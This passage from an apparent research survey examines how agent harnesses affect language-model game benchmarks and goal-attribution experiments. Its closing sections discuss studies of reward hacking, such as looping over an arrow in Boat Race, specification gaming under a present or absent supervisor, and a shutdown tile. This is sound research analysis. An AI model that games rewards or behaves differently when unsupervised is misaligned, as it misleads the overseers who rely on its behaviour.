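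A follow-up post, *The Brave Wanderer*, tested the same model and harness, with the same number of actions, on a fan-made variant of FireRed whose walkthroughs, the blogger believes, were not in the training data. The agent only got to the middle of the prologue's first mission. The blogger estimates that a person would need 40 to 60 minutes to get that far, compared with 2.5 to 3 hours to match the agent's progress in the original game. This resembles a drop in performance under perturbation, and it would fit a model that had relied on a memorized route in the original. But the variant has a new story and may simply be harder, and each game was run only once.

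The model still matters when the harness stays the same. *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* reports that Kimi K3 was only midway through Viridian Forest after 1,999 actions in this harness, roughly where Fable 5 had been after 700. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), three models reached the first badge of Pokémon Blue, but Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames of game time, GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474, and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. A test that recorded only whether they got the badge would have missed this difference.

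### How ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent

Recall is much less of a problem in ARC-AGI-3, because its games are designed to be new and come without instructions. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours.

The benchmark's score is Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. Suppose that a fairly typical successful human needs h actions to complete a level, and the agent needs a. The agent's score for that level is

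S = min((h/a)², 1.15)

An agent that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1%, and a level it doesn't complete scores zero. Later levels count for more. If the agent completes the first k of a game's n levels, its score for the game is

E = min(1 + 2 + … + k, 1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The first term stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the others. The benchmark score is the average of E over all games. Because of the square, a harness that halves the number of actions can quadruple the score without helping the agent complete any more levels.

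The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing models through companies' interfaces, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the public games are deliberately easier and share few mechanics with the private ones. The difference between scores on two of these sets therefore doesn't measure the effect of a harness.

In the ARC Prize Foundation's early tests, that effect varied widely between games. The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. The Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in the game TR87, but in BP35 the model scored 0.0% with and without it. The effect could also differ between a game and its perturbed version.

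### OpenAI's two settings

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays to find out why GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% on the semi-private games and Claude Opus 4.7 only 0.18%. It describes three common failures, all of which it attributes to the models. They saw what an action did but didn't turn it into a general rule, mistook the game for a familiar one such as Tetris, or completed a level without learning anything they could use on the next.

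OpenAI followed up this analysis by looking at attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, and concluded that much of the model's confusion came from the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. For example, if the model worked out privately that a door opens only while a block covers a switch, but replied with just the name of a move, then on its next turn it would see the move but not the rule, and would have to work the rule out again.

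Rolling truncation deleted the moves as well once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a single frame takes 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 42 frames. In a game that lasts hundreds of actions, it would lose the early levels, which are meant to teach it how the game works.

OpenAI reran the public games with retained reasoning and with compaction instead of truncation. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. An independent replication would be useful, because OpenAI ran both conditions itself and recommends the same settings to its API customers. Because the score squares efficiency, 41% fewer actions on the same levels could have produced the whole increase. But OpenAI also shows Sol solving all six levels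 of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

This undermines some of the earlier diagnoses. A model that doesn't apply a lesson on the next level may be unable to learn it, or may have learned it and lost it when the harness deleted its reasoning. But keeping the reasoning might not always have helped. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, and it kept acting on a version of that belief on the second. Better memory might have entrenched the mistake. This seems to have happened to o3 in Pokémon Red. According to the *Research Notes*, it misjudged where the first Pokémon were, remembered the wrong spot and searched around it for hundreds of actions.

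*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports semi-private ARC-AGI-3 scores of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's 38.3% is from the public games, which are easier, so it doesn't show that Sol is ahead of Opus 5.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026 the foundation tested one model in both of its official configurations on the semi-private games. The Standard harness is the one that relies on the model's visible notes, and the Provider Adapter is the one with retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies (the last column is the difference in percentage points):

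| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different rows. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised the score by 35.9 points at maximum effort and by 80.5 points at low effort. This 44.6-point difference is an interaction between reasoning effort and harness. Going from low to maximum effort raised the score by 45.2 points in the Standard harness but made almost no difference in the Provider Adapter.

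If the rows for low and maximum effort were two different models, a test in the Standard harness would put one far ahead, and a test in the Provider Adapter would show a tie. A ceiling effect explains part of this difference between harnesses but doesn't seem to explain all of it, because on the log-odds scale the gap between low and maximum effort is still 2.07 in the Standard harness and 0.36 in the Provider Adapter. That scale is only a rough guide here because RHAE isn't a success rate.

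A plausible reason is that a model that has to reconstruct the game on every turn benefits more from thinking longer than one that keeps its earlier conclusions. The costs fit this explanation. In the Standard harness, the run at maximum effort cost about $26,000 and the run at low effort about $38,000, even though the model reasons more before each reply at maximum effort. But ARC Prize didn't test the explanation, and one result doesn't fit it well. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. Each setting has only one score, so it is hard to tell whether that reversal is real.

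When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the ARC Prize Foundation planned to keep special harnesses off its official leaderboard. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now covers both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. There is a separate dispute over which of the two better represents the model.

### PRO-LONG

Models and harnesses don't always interact this strongly. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with ordinary coding agents, which could write files and run programs while they played the public games. They then added a log of every observation, action and outcome, which the harness recorded and the model could search with code. Each game allowed at most 500 actions. GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% without the log and 41.2% with it, over five runs. Across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, the log added between 15.7 and 21.0 points, so the gaps between these models changed by at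 most 5.3 points and were much the same with either version of the harness.

The benefit varied far more between games. In m0r0, where the agent steers two blocks through a maze, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. In cd82, GPT-5.5 did well with or without the log. Fox and colleagues think this is because the current screen largely reveals the rules.

ARC Prize had used a replay of GPT-5.5 playing cd82 as an example of a misleading analogy, because the model treated the game as a sand simulation or a colour-filling puzzle. The model played better in a harness that had code tools and let it submit up to 20 actions at a time, so the false analogy wasn't a fixed property of the model. There is no way to tell which of the differences was responsible for the improvement.

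Fox and colleagues also found that results varied considerably between runs. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% with the log, but 60.1% when only the best of its five attempts at each game was counted. An experimenter who compared the best of five runs on an original game with the average run on a perturbed one could therefore report a 19-point drop even if the perturbation had no effect. The study's highest score, 97.4% for Fable 5, likewise counts the better of two attempts, with a limit of 2,000 actions. Fable 5 scored 94.6% on the first attempt alone.

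ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in the PRO-LONG harness. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize says such results reflect the combined performance of the model and its tools. A change in how the guards move could make the patrol program outdated.

### What a change of harness leaves open

Swapping a complete harness changes many things at once. OpenAI turned on two settings together, so its result doesn't show how much each contributed. The PokéAgent harness differed from the coding agents in memory, feedback and tools. To find out which part mattered, researchers would need to change one part at a time and keep the rest the same.

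Goals are even harder to infer, because a better score doesn't show what the agent was pursuing. If a model fails in one harness and wins in another, we learn that it is capable of winning, but not what it would do if winning required something else. Astra's 99.9% is consistent with an agent that is trying to win each game, but also with one that is trying to make the next level appear, because the two always coincide in these games, as the coin and the right-hand wall did in CoinRun.

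A new harness may also introduce new goals. In the competition that Karten and colleagues organised, the third-place team split the route through Emerald into seven phases and wrote a separate prompt for each. Another team, Deepest, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a guidebook with instructions on which Pokémon to choose and whom to visit, along with pictures of the buildings it had to find. Its agent reached the end in 649 steps, fewer than any other finisher. If an experimenter moved the gym leader to a different building, this agent might well go to the building in the picture. Without the picture, the same model might search for the gym leader, or it might still go to the old building because it remembered the game from training.

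## Experiments that change one part of the harness

Experiments that remove or replace one component of a harness can show what that component contributes for a given model and game. Most of these experiments, like the comparisons of complete harnesses, use unaltered games. They can therefore indicate which components could distort a perturbation test, but they don't measure the distortion.

### What the model sees

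Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments*, built a harness with two modules that they could switch on separately. The perception module reads the state of the game from its software and gives the model a text table of objects and coordinates. The memory module supplies recent states and moves, and asks the model to reflect on its last move. They tested six models on four puzzle games, with three runs for each combination of modules. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are much weaker than current ones. These are the mean scores of the three strongest in three of the games:

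| Game | Model | Neither | Memory | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Sokoban | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Sokoban | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Tetris | o4-mini | 15.0 | 14.7 | 38.0 | 25.3 |
| Tetris | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.3 | 15.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 |
| Tetris | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.0 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 16.3 |
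| Candy Crush | o4-mini | 110.7 | 202.3 | 32.0 | 487.3 |
| Candy Crush | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 177.3 | 93.7 | 386.7 | 416.3 |
| Candy Crush | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 126.3 | 187.3 | 270.3 | 484.0 |

In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, memory alone didn't raise the scores of o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro, while perception alone multiplied them by four to six. Without the table, misreading the board apparently limited these models more than poor planning did. If an experimenter moved a target and an agent without the table pushed the box to the wrong square, a reasonable first guess would be that it had misread the board. The other three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick) scored zero in every condition, so accurate coordinates weren't enough for them.

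Three runs are too few to confirm the smaller differences. For example, o4-mini scored higher in Tetris with the perception module alone than with both modules, but its scores varied so much between runs that this could easily be chance.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ten models with and without the whole harness. The average score rose with the harness in all four games, with p-values from 0.002 for Candy Crush to 0.049 for Tetris. After Holm's correction for testing four games at once, only Candy Crush and Sokoban remain significant at the 5% level. *lmgame-Bench* reports that 60% of runs beat random play without its harness and 86.7% did with it. The two papers share several authors and much of the same harness, so this isn't independent confirmation.

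*GlyphBench* tested newer models on the survival game Craftax, presented as pixels, as the game's original text description, or as a grid of text symbols with a legend. With the Guided Memory harness and high reasoning effort held fixed, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward from the symbol grid, 3.7% from pixels and 0.3% from the original text. GPT-5.6's Luna and Terra models also scored highest with the grid. Each score is an average over only five episodes.

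Text isn't always easier for a model to use than a picture. A list of coordinates helped in Sokoban, but in Craftax the original text gave Sol the lowest score of the three formats. *GlyphBench* suggests that with the symbol grid, the model doesn't have to rebuild a map from coordinates. In a perturbation test that used the original text, Sol's score would have been too low to fall any further.

The wording of what the model reads also affects its score. *lmgame-Bench* found that even carefully hand-tuned prompts could produce scores that differed by more than one standard deviation. In the courtroom game Ace Attorney, models whose output resembled fans' transcripts of the game tended to score higher. This link disappeared after the experimenters masked names, paraphrased the text and required the models to reason. Some of the earlier success may have come from recalling the script, which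 an observer could have mistaken for an effort to win the case.

### Memory

In 2048, where the player slides and merges numbered tiles, Zhang and colleagues found that memory greatly helped the weaker models. Llama 4 Maverick rose from 44.6 to 98.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 57.8 to 102.5 and GPT-4o from 70.4 to 107.0. But random play scored 100.4, so memory only raised these models from far below random play to about its level. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor scores to models repeating invalid moves. If so, memory helped the agents stop getting stuck but did not necessarily make them play well. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already scored 120.5 without memory, gained nothing from it.

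Perception improved Candy Crush scores at least as much as memory did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, although they conclude that memory is crucial. Averaged over the six models, memory alone added 42 points and perception alone added 61. Together they added 208, about twice the sum of the separate effects. So even for one set of models in one game, the effect of memory depended on whether the harness also included perception, in which case memory added 147 points instead of 42. Perhaps a record of past boards is useful only to a model that can read them.

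*GlyphBench* also found that the harness's effect depended on reasoning effort. At high effort, the Guided Memory harness improved Terra's score and slightly improved Sol's, but Luna did better with the basic harness. As effort increased, Sol's score levelled off near 11% in the basic harness but kept rising in Guided Memory, reaching 15.8% at maximum effort. A researcher who tested only at high effort would have concluded that the harness hardly mattered for Sol.

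Guided Memory also adds advice and model calls, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory. The averages are uncertain too, because with five episodes, a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.24 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

Memory can also determine whether an experiment tests anything. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) ran three small open models (12 to 14 billion parameters) in five games with hidden information, such as simple forms of poker and Liar's Dice. They recorded every decision and compared it with a computed near-optimal strategy.

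Suppose an agent without memory repeatedly plays a game with no dice or shuffled cards against an opponent who always makes the same move. The agent gets exactly the same prompt at its first decision in each game, so with greedy decoding (temperature 0) it will normally choose the same move every time. The record is the same whether the agent has worked out that this move is best or makes it by reflex whatever the prompt contains.

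Kingston and colleagues therefore use what they call an admissibility gate. Before they count a score for an agent's beliefs as evidence about the model, they check that the agent saw different prompts and that its action or stated belief responded to them. If the agent never saw two different states, they withhold the score and record the structure of the game as the cause. If the states differed and the agent didn't respond, they record a failed check.

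Kingston and colleagues first tested models without memory and at temperature 0. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the near-optimal strategy varied its action, the model's action never varied with the state. They then added memory in steps, calling each sequence of steps a ladder, and constant actions became less common in 9 of the 13 ladders they could test. This is only suggestive, because if constant actions were equally likely to become more or less common in each ladder, they would become less common in at least 9 of the 13 about 13% of the time. Raising the temperature to 0.2 also made constant actions less common, although some of the new variation may come from random sampling.

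The same problem can arise in a perturbation test. If an experimenter moves a coin that is outside the agent's view, the prompts for the original and perturbed games may be identical until the coin comes into view. An agent that keeps walking right during that time hasn't ignored the coin's new location, because its prompt is the same as in the original game.

Asking the agent what it believes may not resolve the ambiguity. Kingston and colleagues asked each model, in a separate call, what it believed about the opponent's hidden state. Where the models' actions responded to that state, those actions matched the best response to the stated belief at most 19 percentage points more often than chance.

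### Tools

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* compares three versions of a harness on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. In the first, the agent cannot revise the harness. In the second, it can revise only its notes as it plays. In the third, it can also write tools, reusable instructions called skills, and hooks, which are rules that run automatically after certain events. Each run allowed up to 2,000 actions.

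In TR87, the game in which GPT-5.6 Terra misread the screen, the model cleared 1 of 6 levels in 1,415 actions when it could revise only its notes, and all 6 in 256 actions when it could also write tools. The model had mistaken symbols of 5 by 5 cells for 7 by 7, and it couldn't compare them reliably by eye. It wrote a tool to match the symbols from their pixels and then solved the second level in 32 actions.

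These are the average scores over all 25 games:

| Model | No revision | Notes only | Notes, skills, tools and hooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1% | 25.9% | 38.2% |

TR87 is an extreme case, chosen because the two revisable harnesses diverged so sharply there. For Terra, the fuller harness did better than the notes-only one in 17 games and worse in 8. TR87 and one other game account for 7.6 points of the fuller harness's 12.3-point average gain.

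The fuller harness may also help one model and hurt another. In the game vc33, Opus 4.8 and Terra each cleared 4 of 7 levels when they could revise only their notes. With the fuller harness, Opus 4.8 cleared all 7 and Terra cleared 1. If this pattern were reliable, it would be a large interaction between model and harness, but the paper reports no repeat runs for ARC-AGI-3, so either result could be due to chance.

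The fuller harness allowed three new kinds of revision, but tools probably account for most of its effect. The agents ran their own tools 132 times per game with Opus 4.8 and 197 times with Terra, and hardly ever wrote hooks. They also used their notes less, by 17% and 24% respectively. Adding to the harness therefore changed how the agents used notes, even though the code for notes stayed the same. An agent that has moved its knowledge of a game from notes into a program may respond differently when the game changes, because a program will usually apply the old rule exactly, while a note can be vague or hedged.

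### Stopping and resetting

The controller can affect play without supplying any new information about the game. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested this with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The baseline prompt tells the agent to continue until it has completed the task. The "stop and report" prompt tells it to stop and report back if it is unsure how to proceed. Nobody answers the report, but the controller resumes the conversation, reminding the agent to work towards the goal and suggesting that it reread the description of the environment if necessary. The baseline agent gets the same reminder if it stops early, but its prompt doesn't encourage it to stop.

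Rodionov then added scripted resets. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent that reaches "game over" must reset the level before trying again. The agent's instructions already included this rule, but in the new version the controller reset the level and the prompt forbade the agent to do so. For comparison, Rodionov also ran an agent specialised for ARC-AGI-3. This agent organises its observations by level and attempt and must maintain a written account of how the game works.

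These are average scores on the 25 public games. Nearly all are means of three complete passes through the games, but the specialised agent's score with Sol at maximum effort is a mean of two.

| Model and effort | Baseline | Stop and report | With scripted resets | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
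| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

The single instruction added between 1.37 and 7.29 percentage points. Scripted resets then closed about 34–60% of the remaining gap to the specialised agent. Rodionov presents these as differences between averages and doesn't claim that each is statistically significant, but the four agents rank in the same order in every row.

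The instruction also seems to help beyond the games Rodionov developed it for. In AGI Maze, a collection of text mazes with hidden walls, it raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.23 points, and lowered it by 0.20 points in the eighth. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the changes ranged from −1.50 to +2.25 points.

The main caveat is that the better agents also did more computation. When an agent stops to report a problem, it has to describe the problem, and it may then reread the instructions and think again. The gain could come from the extra thinking, from its timing or from rereading the instructions. Rodionov measures token use with a weighted total that counts output in full, new input at a sixth and cached input at a sixtieth. On this measure, "stop and report" used 52% more than the baseline for GPT-5.5 at high effort. Better play may explain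 part of the increase, because an agent that reaches more levels has more to do.

Extra computation is a less convincing explanation for Sol at extra high effort, where the instruction added 6.5 points with only 2% more weighted tokens and scripted resets added another 7.3 points with 11% more. A change in where the agent uses its computation could still explain both gains.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* shows why it is worth comparing harnesses with equal computation. On Terminal-Bench, agents using the original harness solved 67.6% of tasks on average in a single attempt. When agents could see test results and revise the harness for each task, they solved 85.6% in at least one of five rounds. But agents that kept the original harness and revised only their solutions solved 87.1% in five rounds. Someone who compared the revised harness only with a single attempt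 could have credited the revisions with a gain that came largely from extra attempts.

A perturbation is likely to confuse an agent, so an agent with the "stop and report" instruction will tend to get a reminder of its goal just when the game has changed. If it then keeps pursuing that goal, the reminder may be part of the reason, which complicates goal attribution.

Rodionov also gave agents seven tutorial mazes, with open maps, before the scored maze. This practice lowered GPT-5.5's score in all four comparisons, by up to 8.5 points. It helped Sol at extra high effort and had mixed effects at maximum effort.

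The tutorials reversed the order of the two models. At extra high effort in the baseline harness, GPT-5.5 scored 63.3% to Sol's 60.4% without tutorials, but 58.4% to Sol's 62.6% with them. Rodionov doesn't establish why practice hurt. Practice added a long history to each run, and the habits that work with an open map may not suit a hidden one. Perturbation experiments often let the agent play the original game first, and that practice could lower its later score even if the experimenter changed nothing.

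### Illegal moves and retries

There is less evidence about what a harness should do after an illegal move. Gumaan's comparison of ways to ask the model again is fairly well controlled, but it covers repeated moves in very small models, not whether an agent eventually wins.

Every benchmark needs some rule, and the rule affects the meaning of its scores. In AGI Maze, an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is but still uses up a step. If m is the maze's reference number of steps and the agent solves it in a steps, its score in Rodionov's experiments is

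100 · min(1, (0.7m/a)²)

An agent that needs 0.7m steps scores 100. If bumping into walls adds 20% more steps, it scores 69. An agent that reaches its limit of 5m steps without finishing scores zero.

Suppose an experimenter adds a wall across the agent's usual route. The agent may bump into it, look for a way around and still reach the exit, but it will lose points for the bumps. If the harness rejected impossible moves before they reached the game, the score would drop less, even though the agent's goal would be the same. Since the walls are hidden, bumping into them is also a sensible way to explore.

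An interface less tolerant of invalid actions may have contributed to some early deaths in Slay the Spire 2, a game in which the player builds a deck of cards and fights through a series of floors. In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran an existing agent, CharTyr, and found that its frequent invalid actions compounded into early defeats. It lost all five games, reaching floor 5.6 on average. Their own harness, which lets the model repair an invalid reply within the same decision, did much better with the same main model. But the two systems also differed in memory, prompts and how they grouped actions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the repairs helped.

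### How little ten games establish

Cheng and colleagues designed their harness so that they could switch individual layers of memory on and off. It builds a fresh prompt for every decision instead of adding to a growing conversation. The prompt can include summaries of earlier games and "skills", which are written pieces of strategy that the harness retrieves in matching situations. Gemini 3.1 Pro played ten games in each of five conditions:

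| Condition | Wins |
|---|---|
| Stripped-down prompt, no skills | 3/10 |
| Full prompt, no skills | 4/10 |
| Full prompt, handwritten skills | 6/10 |
| Full prompt, skills from templates | 6/10 |
| Full prompt, handwritten skills and summaries of past games | 6/10 |

The win rate was 30% in the stripped-down condition and 60% with skills, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time if skills made no difference (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). The 95% interval for the true win rate runs from 10.8% to 60.3% in the stripped-down condition and from 31.3% to 83.2% with skills. The agent with skills would have needed 9 wins in 10 to reach p < 0.05 against the stripped-down condition's 3 in 10.

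The stripped-down condition also has a different prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the skills. With the full prompt in both conditions, the difference is only 4 wins against 6 (p of about 0.66). Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the result is directional. Even when they pooled the three conditions with skills (18 wins out of 30) and the two without (7 out of 20), p was 0.148.

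If the true win rates were 30% and 60%, an experimenter would need roughly 42 games in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Perturbation tests require more games. Suppose an experimenter compares one model's perturbation drop in two harnesses, with ten games in each of the four conditions and win rates near 50%. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the drops is about ±62 percentage points. Comparing that difference between two models, with the same number of games per condition, involves eight win rates and raises the margin to about ±88 points.

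Skills that help one model may not help another. Cheng and colleagues gave two other models the skills and summaries they had developed with Gemini, and ran five games per condition. On a score that rewards progress, Qwen 3.6 27B rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Neither model won a game with or without the skills and summaries. These samples are even smaller, so the drop in DeepSeek's score is weak evidence of harm.

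The agent's record can include actions that the strategic model didn't choose. A typical game involved 67 calls for strategic decisions, while ordinary code or a cheaper model made roughly 500 other decisions, including many choices of combat target. If an experimenter changed which enemy was worth attacking, the strategic model might never make the choice that the experiment was meant to test.

### The best-supported effects

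The format in which the model sees the game has the best-supported effect on play. Separate studies found large improvements from changing it, with models from 2024 to 2026. In TR87, for example, the agent struggled because it misread the symbols, and it recovered once it could measure them. Better perception did little for models that couldn't plan, and no single format was best everywhere.

The evidence for stopping and resetting is also fairly good. The "stop and report" instruction raised the average in 11 of 12 game comparisons, and scripted resets helped in all four comparisons that tested them. These results come from one researcher and one family of models, and nobody has yet repeated them with equal computation.

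Tools that agents write for themselves produced large average gains for two models, but the gains varied greatly between games and the runs were not repeated. Memory clearly matters in some settings, such as when weak models play 2048, but its benefit is hard to predict for a new agent because it depends so much on the model, the reasoning effort and the other components. The experiments on strategic skills and retry rules are too small, or isolate those parts too poorly, to show whether they help or hurt an agent's chances of winning.

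## Perturbation experiments on language-model agents and what they hold fixed

A few recent studies of language-model agents change the game itself. Most of them use a single harness, so what they imply about goals depends on the instructions, observations and memory that harness gives the model.

### Text grids with a stated goal

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, on grids of text symbols, where the agent had to reach a square marked G. The grids came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from an open field to a maze without loops. Each of the 30 combinations of size and density had ten random grids, and the agent played each grid ten times.

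The harness was minimal, and each turn's prompt contained an explanation of the symbols, an instruction to reach G in as few steps as possible, and the whole current grid, but no record of earlier moves. The model replied with one of four directions. Arghal and colleagues kept its reasoning effort low because it otherwise failed to finish reasoning about large, dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens. Its moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest.

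They then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the agent's starting square with the goal. These changes preserve the grid's size, wall density and shortest path length. None of them produced a significant difference across 300 pairs of grids. For the success rate and the share of optimal moves, the p-values ranged from 0.179 to 0.949 and the largest effect size was 0.109. Arghal and colleagues conclude that task-relevant information, rather than incidental properties of a layout, drives the agent's behaviour.

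A non-significant difference doesn't prove that performance stayed the same; showing that would take an equivalence test. Reflecting the grids may also fail to reveal a directional bias. Suppose an agent is good at heading right and bad at heading left. If the original grids have the goal on the left as often as on the right, reflection makes half of them harder for this agent and half easier, so its average performance doesn't change. A paired test would miss the bias too, because the gains and losses balance. In CoinRun the coin had always been on the right, so moving it could expose a preference for going right. Arghal and colleagues generated their grids at random, so their test may have had little power to detect this kind of bias. Sorting the pairs by the direction of the goal would help.

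The experiment supports the modest claim that GPT-OSS-20B heads for the square named in the prompt and does so about equally well, on average, when the grid is turned around. It can't show what the model would pursue without that instruction, because every prompt included it.

### Full observability and the step limit

Arghal and colleagues showed the agent the whole grid so that they could compute the optimal moves exactly and rule out memory, uncertain beliefs, and the trade-off between exploring and heading for the goal as explanations of a failure.

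They had also tried hiding most of the grid in fog, which lifted permanently from any square the agent had seen. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, backtracked for no reason and headed for dead ends it had already found. An observer who saw only those moves might doubt that it was looking for the goal.

They supplied the full conversation and a list of past positions and moves, raised the reasoning effort to high, and put the model's earlier reasoning back into the history. None of these changes solved the problem. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also backtracked and returned to dead ends. These were informal trials without reported scores, but they are a counterexample to the idea that better memory always fixes this kind of failure. The models' reasoning focused on the next step and hardly ever mentioned past moves, even when the harness supplied them.

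A different harness might still have helped. In a partially observed grid from *Represented but Not Used* (2026), the harness maintains a list of squares known to be free or blocked, adds fresh feedback about the four neighbouring squares and includes an instruction not to rebuild the map from the conversation. Arghal and colleagues' fogged display already kept squares visible once seen, but it didn't mark visited squares or dead-end corridors, and they don't report trying that.

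In their main experiment, Arghal and colleagues also set a strict step limit of 1.5 times the length of the shortest path, to cut off runs in which the agent was stuck moving back and forth. With a shortest path of 8 steps, the agent gets 12. A move in the wrong direction usually uses two steps, one to make it and one to undo it, so the agent can make two such mistakes and still succeed, but not three. The limit is sensible, but it is part of the controller, not the game. They don't compare different limits, and a perturbation that made the agent hesitate could sharply reduce its success rate under this limit but barely change it under one twice as long.

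### The useless key

In another set of grids, Arghal and colleagues put a locked door between the agent and G. The agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached G in all 100 runs. They then removed the door, making the key useless. The agent still reached G in 98.9% of runs, but it collected the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key.

This looks more like evidence of a second goal than anything in the rotated grids does. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always override that association.

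The harness could also explain why an agent fetches the key when there is no door. Arghal and colleagues used the same prompt for all the key tasks, including the ones with no door. It contained a section on how keys and doors work, a bold reminder to pick up the key before trying the door, and a line on every turn recording whether the agent was carrying the key. A model that has just read all this might fetch the key because the prompt made it seem important. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could remove the section on keys when there is no door, or replace K with a meaningless symbol. Arghal and colleagues report neither test.

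The 75% is also less striking than it sounds, because it covers only the roughly 3% of moves in this task that weren't optimal, and a wrong move chosen at random would often bring the agent closer to the key anyway. In a third task, two equally short routes led to G, and the agent took the one with the key in 67.3% of runs. To interpret that figure, we'd need to know how often the agent takes that route when the key is absent, which the results don't include. The agent reached G in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce with about 100 runs of each.

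### Gridworlds with no stated goal

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. They gave four models the grid, the available moves and the last four steps of history, but left out the objective, the rewards and the safety rules, partly so that the models wouldn't recognise a famous test and imitate safe behaviour.

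One environment, Distributional Shift, changes the layout of obstacles. GPT-5-mini averaged −34.12 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged −6.54, where the best possible score is around 40. The study doesn't compare these with scores on an unshifted layout, so they don't show how much the change lowered performance. In one failed run that Çağatan and Zhao examined, GPT-5-mini moved up while still below a lava tile because it incorrectly judged that it was lined up with the safe gap. This was a capability failure, and a harness that supplied coordinates might have prevented it.

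Another environment varies whether a supervisor is present. All four models preferred a short path through a penalised region in both cases. Çağatan and Zhao count this as specification gaming, which means earning the visible reward while violating the designer's intention. But the models acted the same way with and without the supervisor, so the result doesn't show that they exploited the supervisor's absence. They may have been taking the shortest path without knowing about the penalty, which the prompt never mentioned.

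Misunderstanding can also make an agent look safe. In an environment with a tile that may shut the agent down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an excellent hidden safety score of 41.27. Its reasoning showed that it mistook the tile, marked I, for an item to collect. It walked into the tile and concluded that it had picked the item up. A legend explaining the symbol could reverse this result, since the model might avoid the tile if it knew the tile could shut it down.

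Çağatan and Zhao tried stating the goal in Boat Race, where an agent can earn reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. From the first score alone, an observer might have concluded that the model preferred the exploit. The Thinking version scored 48.42 without being told to complete laps, so they argue that the missing instruction isn't the main problem. That seems right as a comparison of the two models, but the 31-point change is large enough to alter conclusions about the Instruct model alone.

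### A grid puzzle with four stressors

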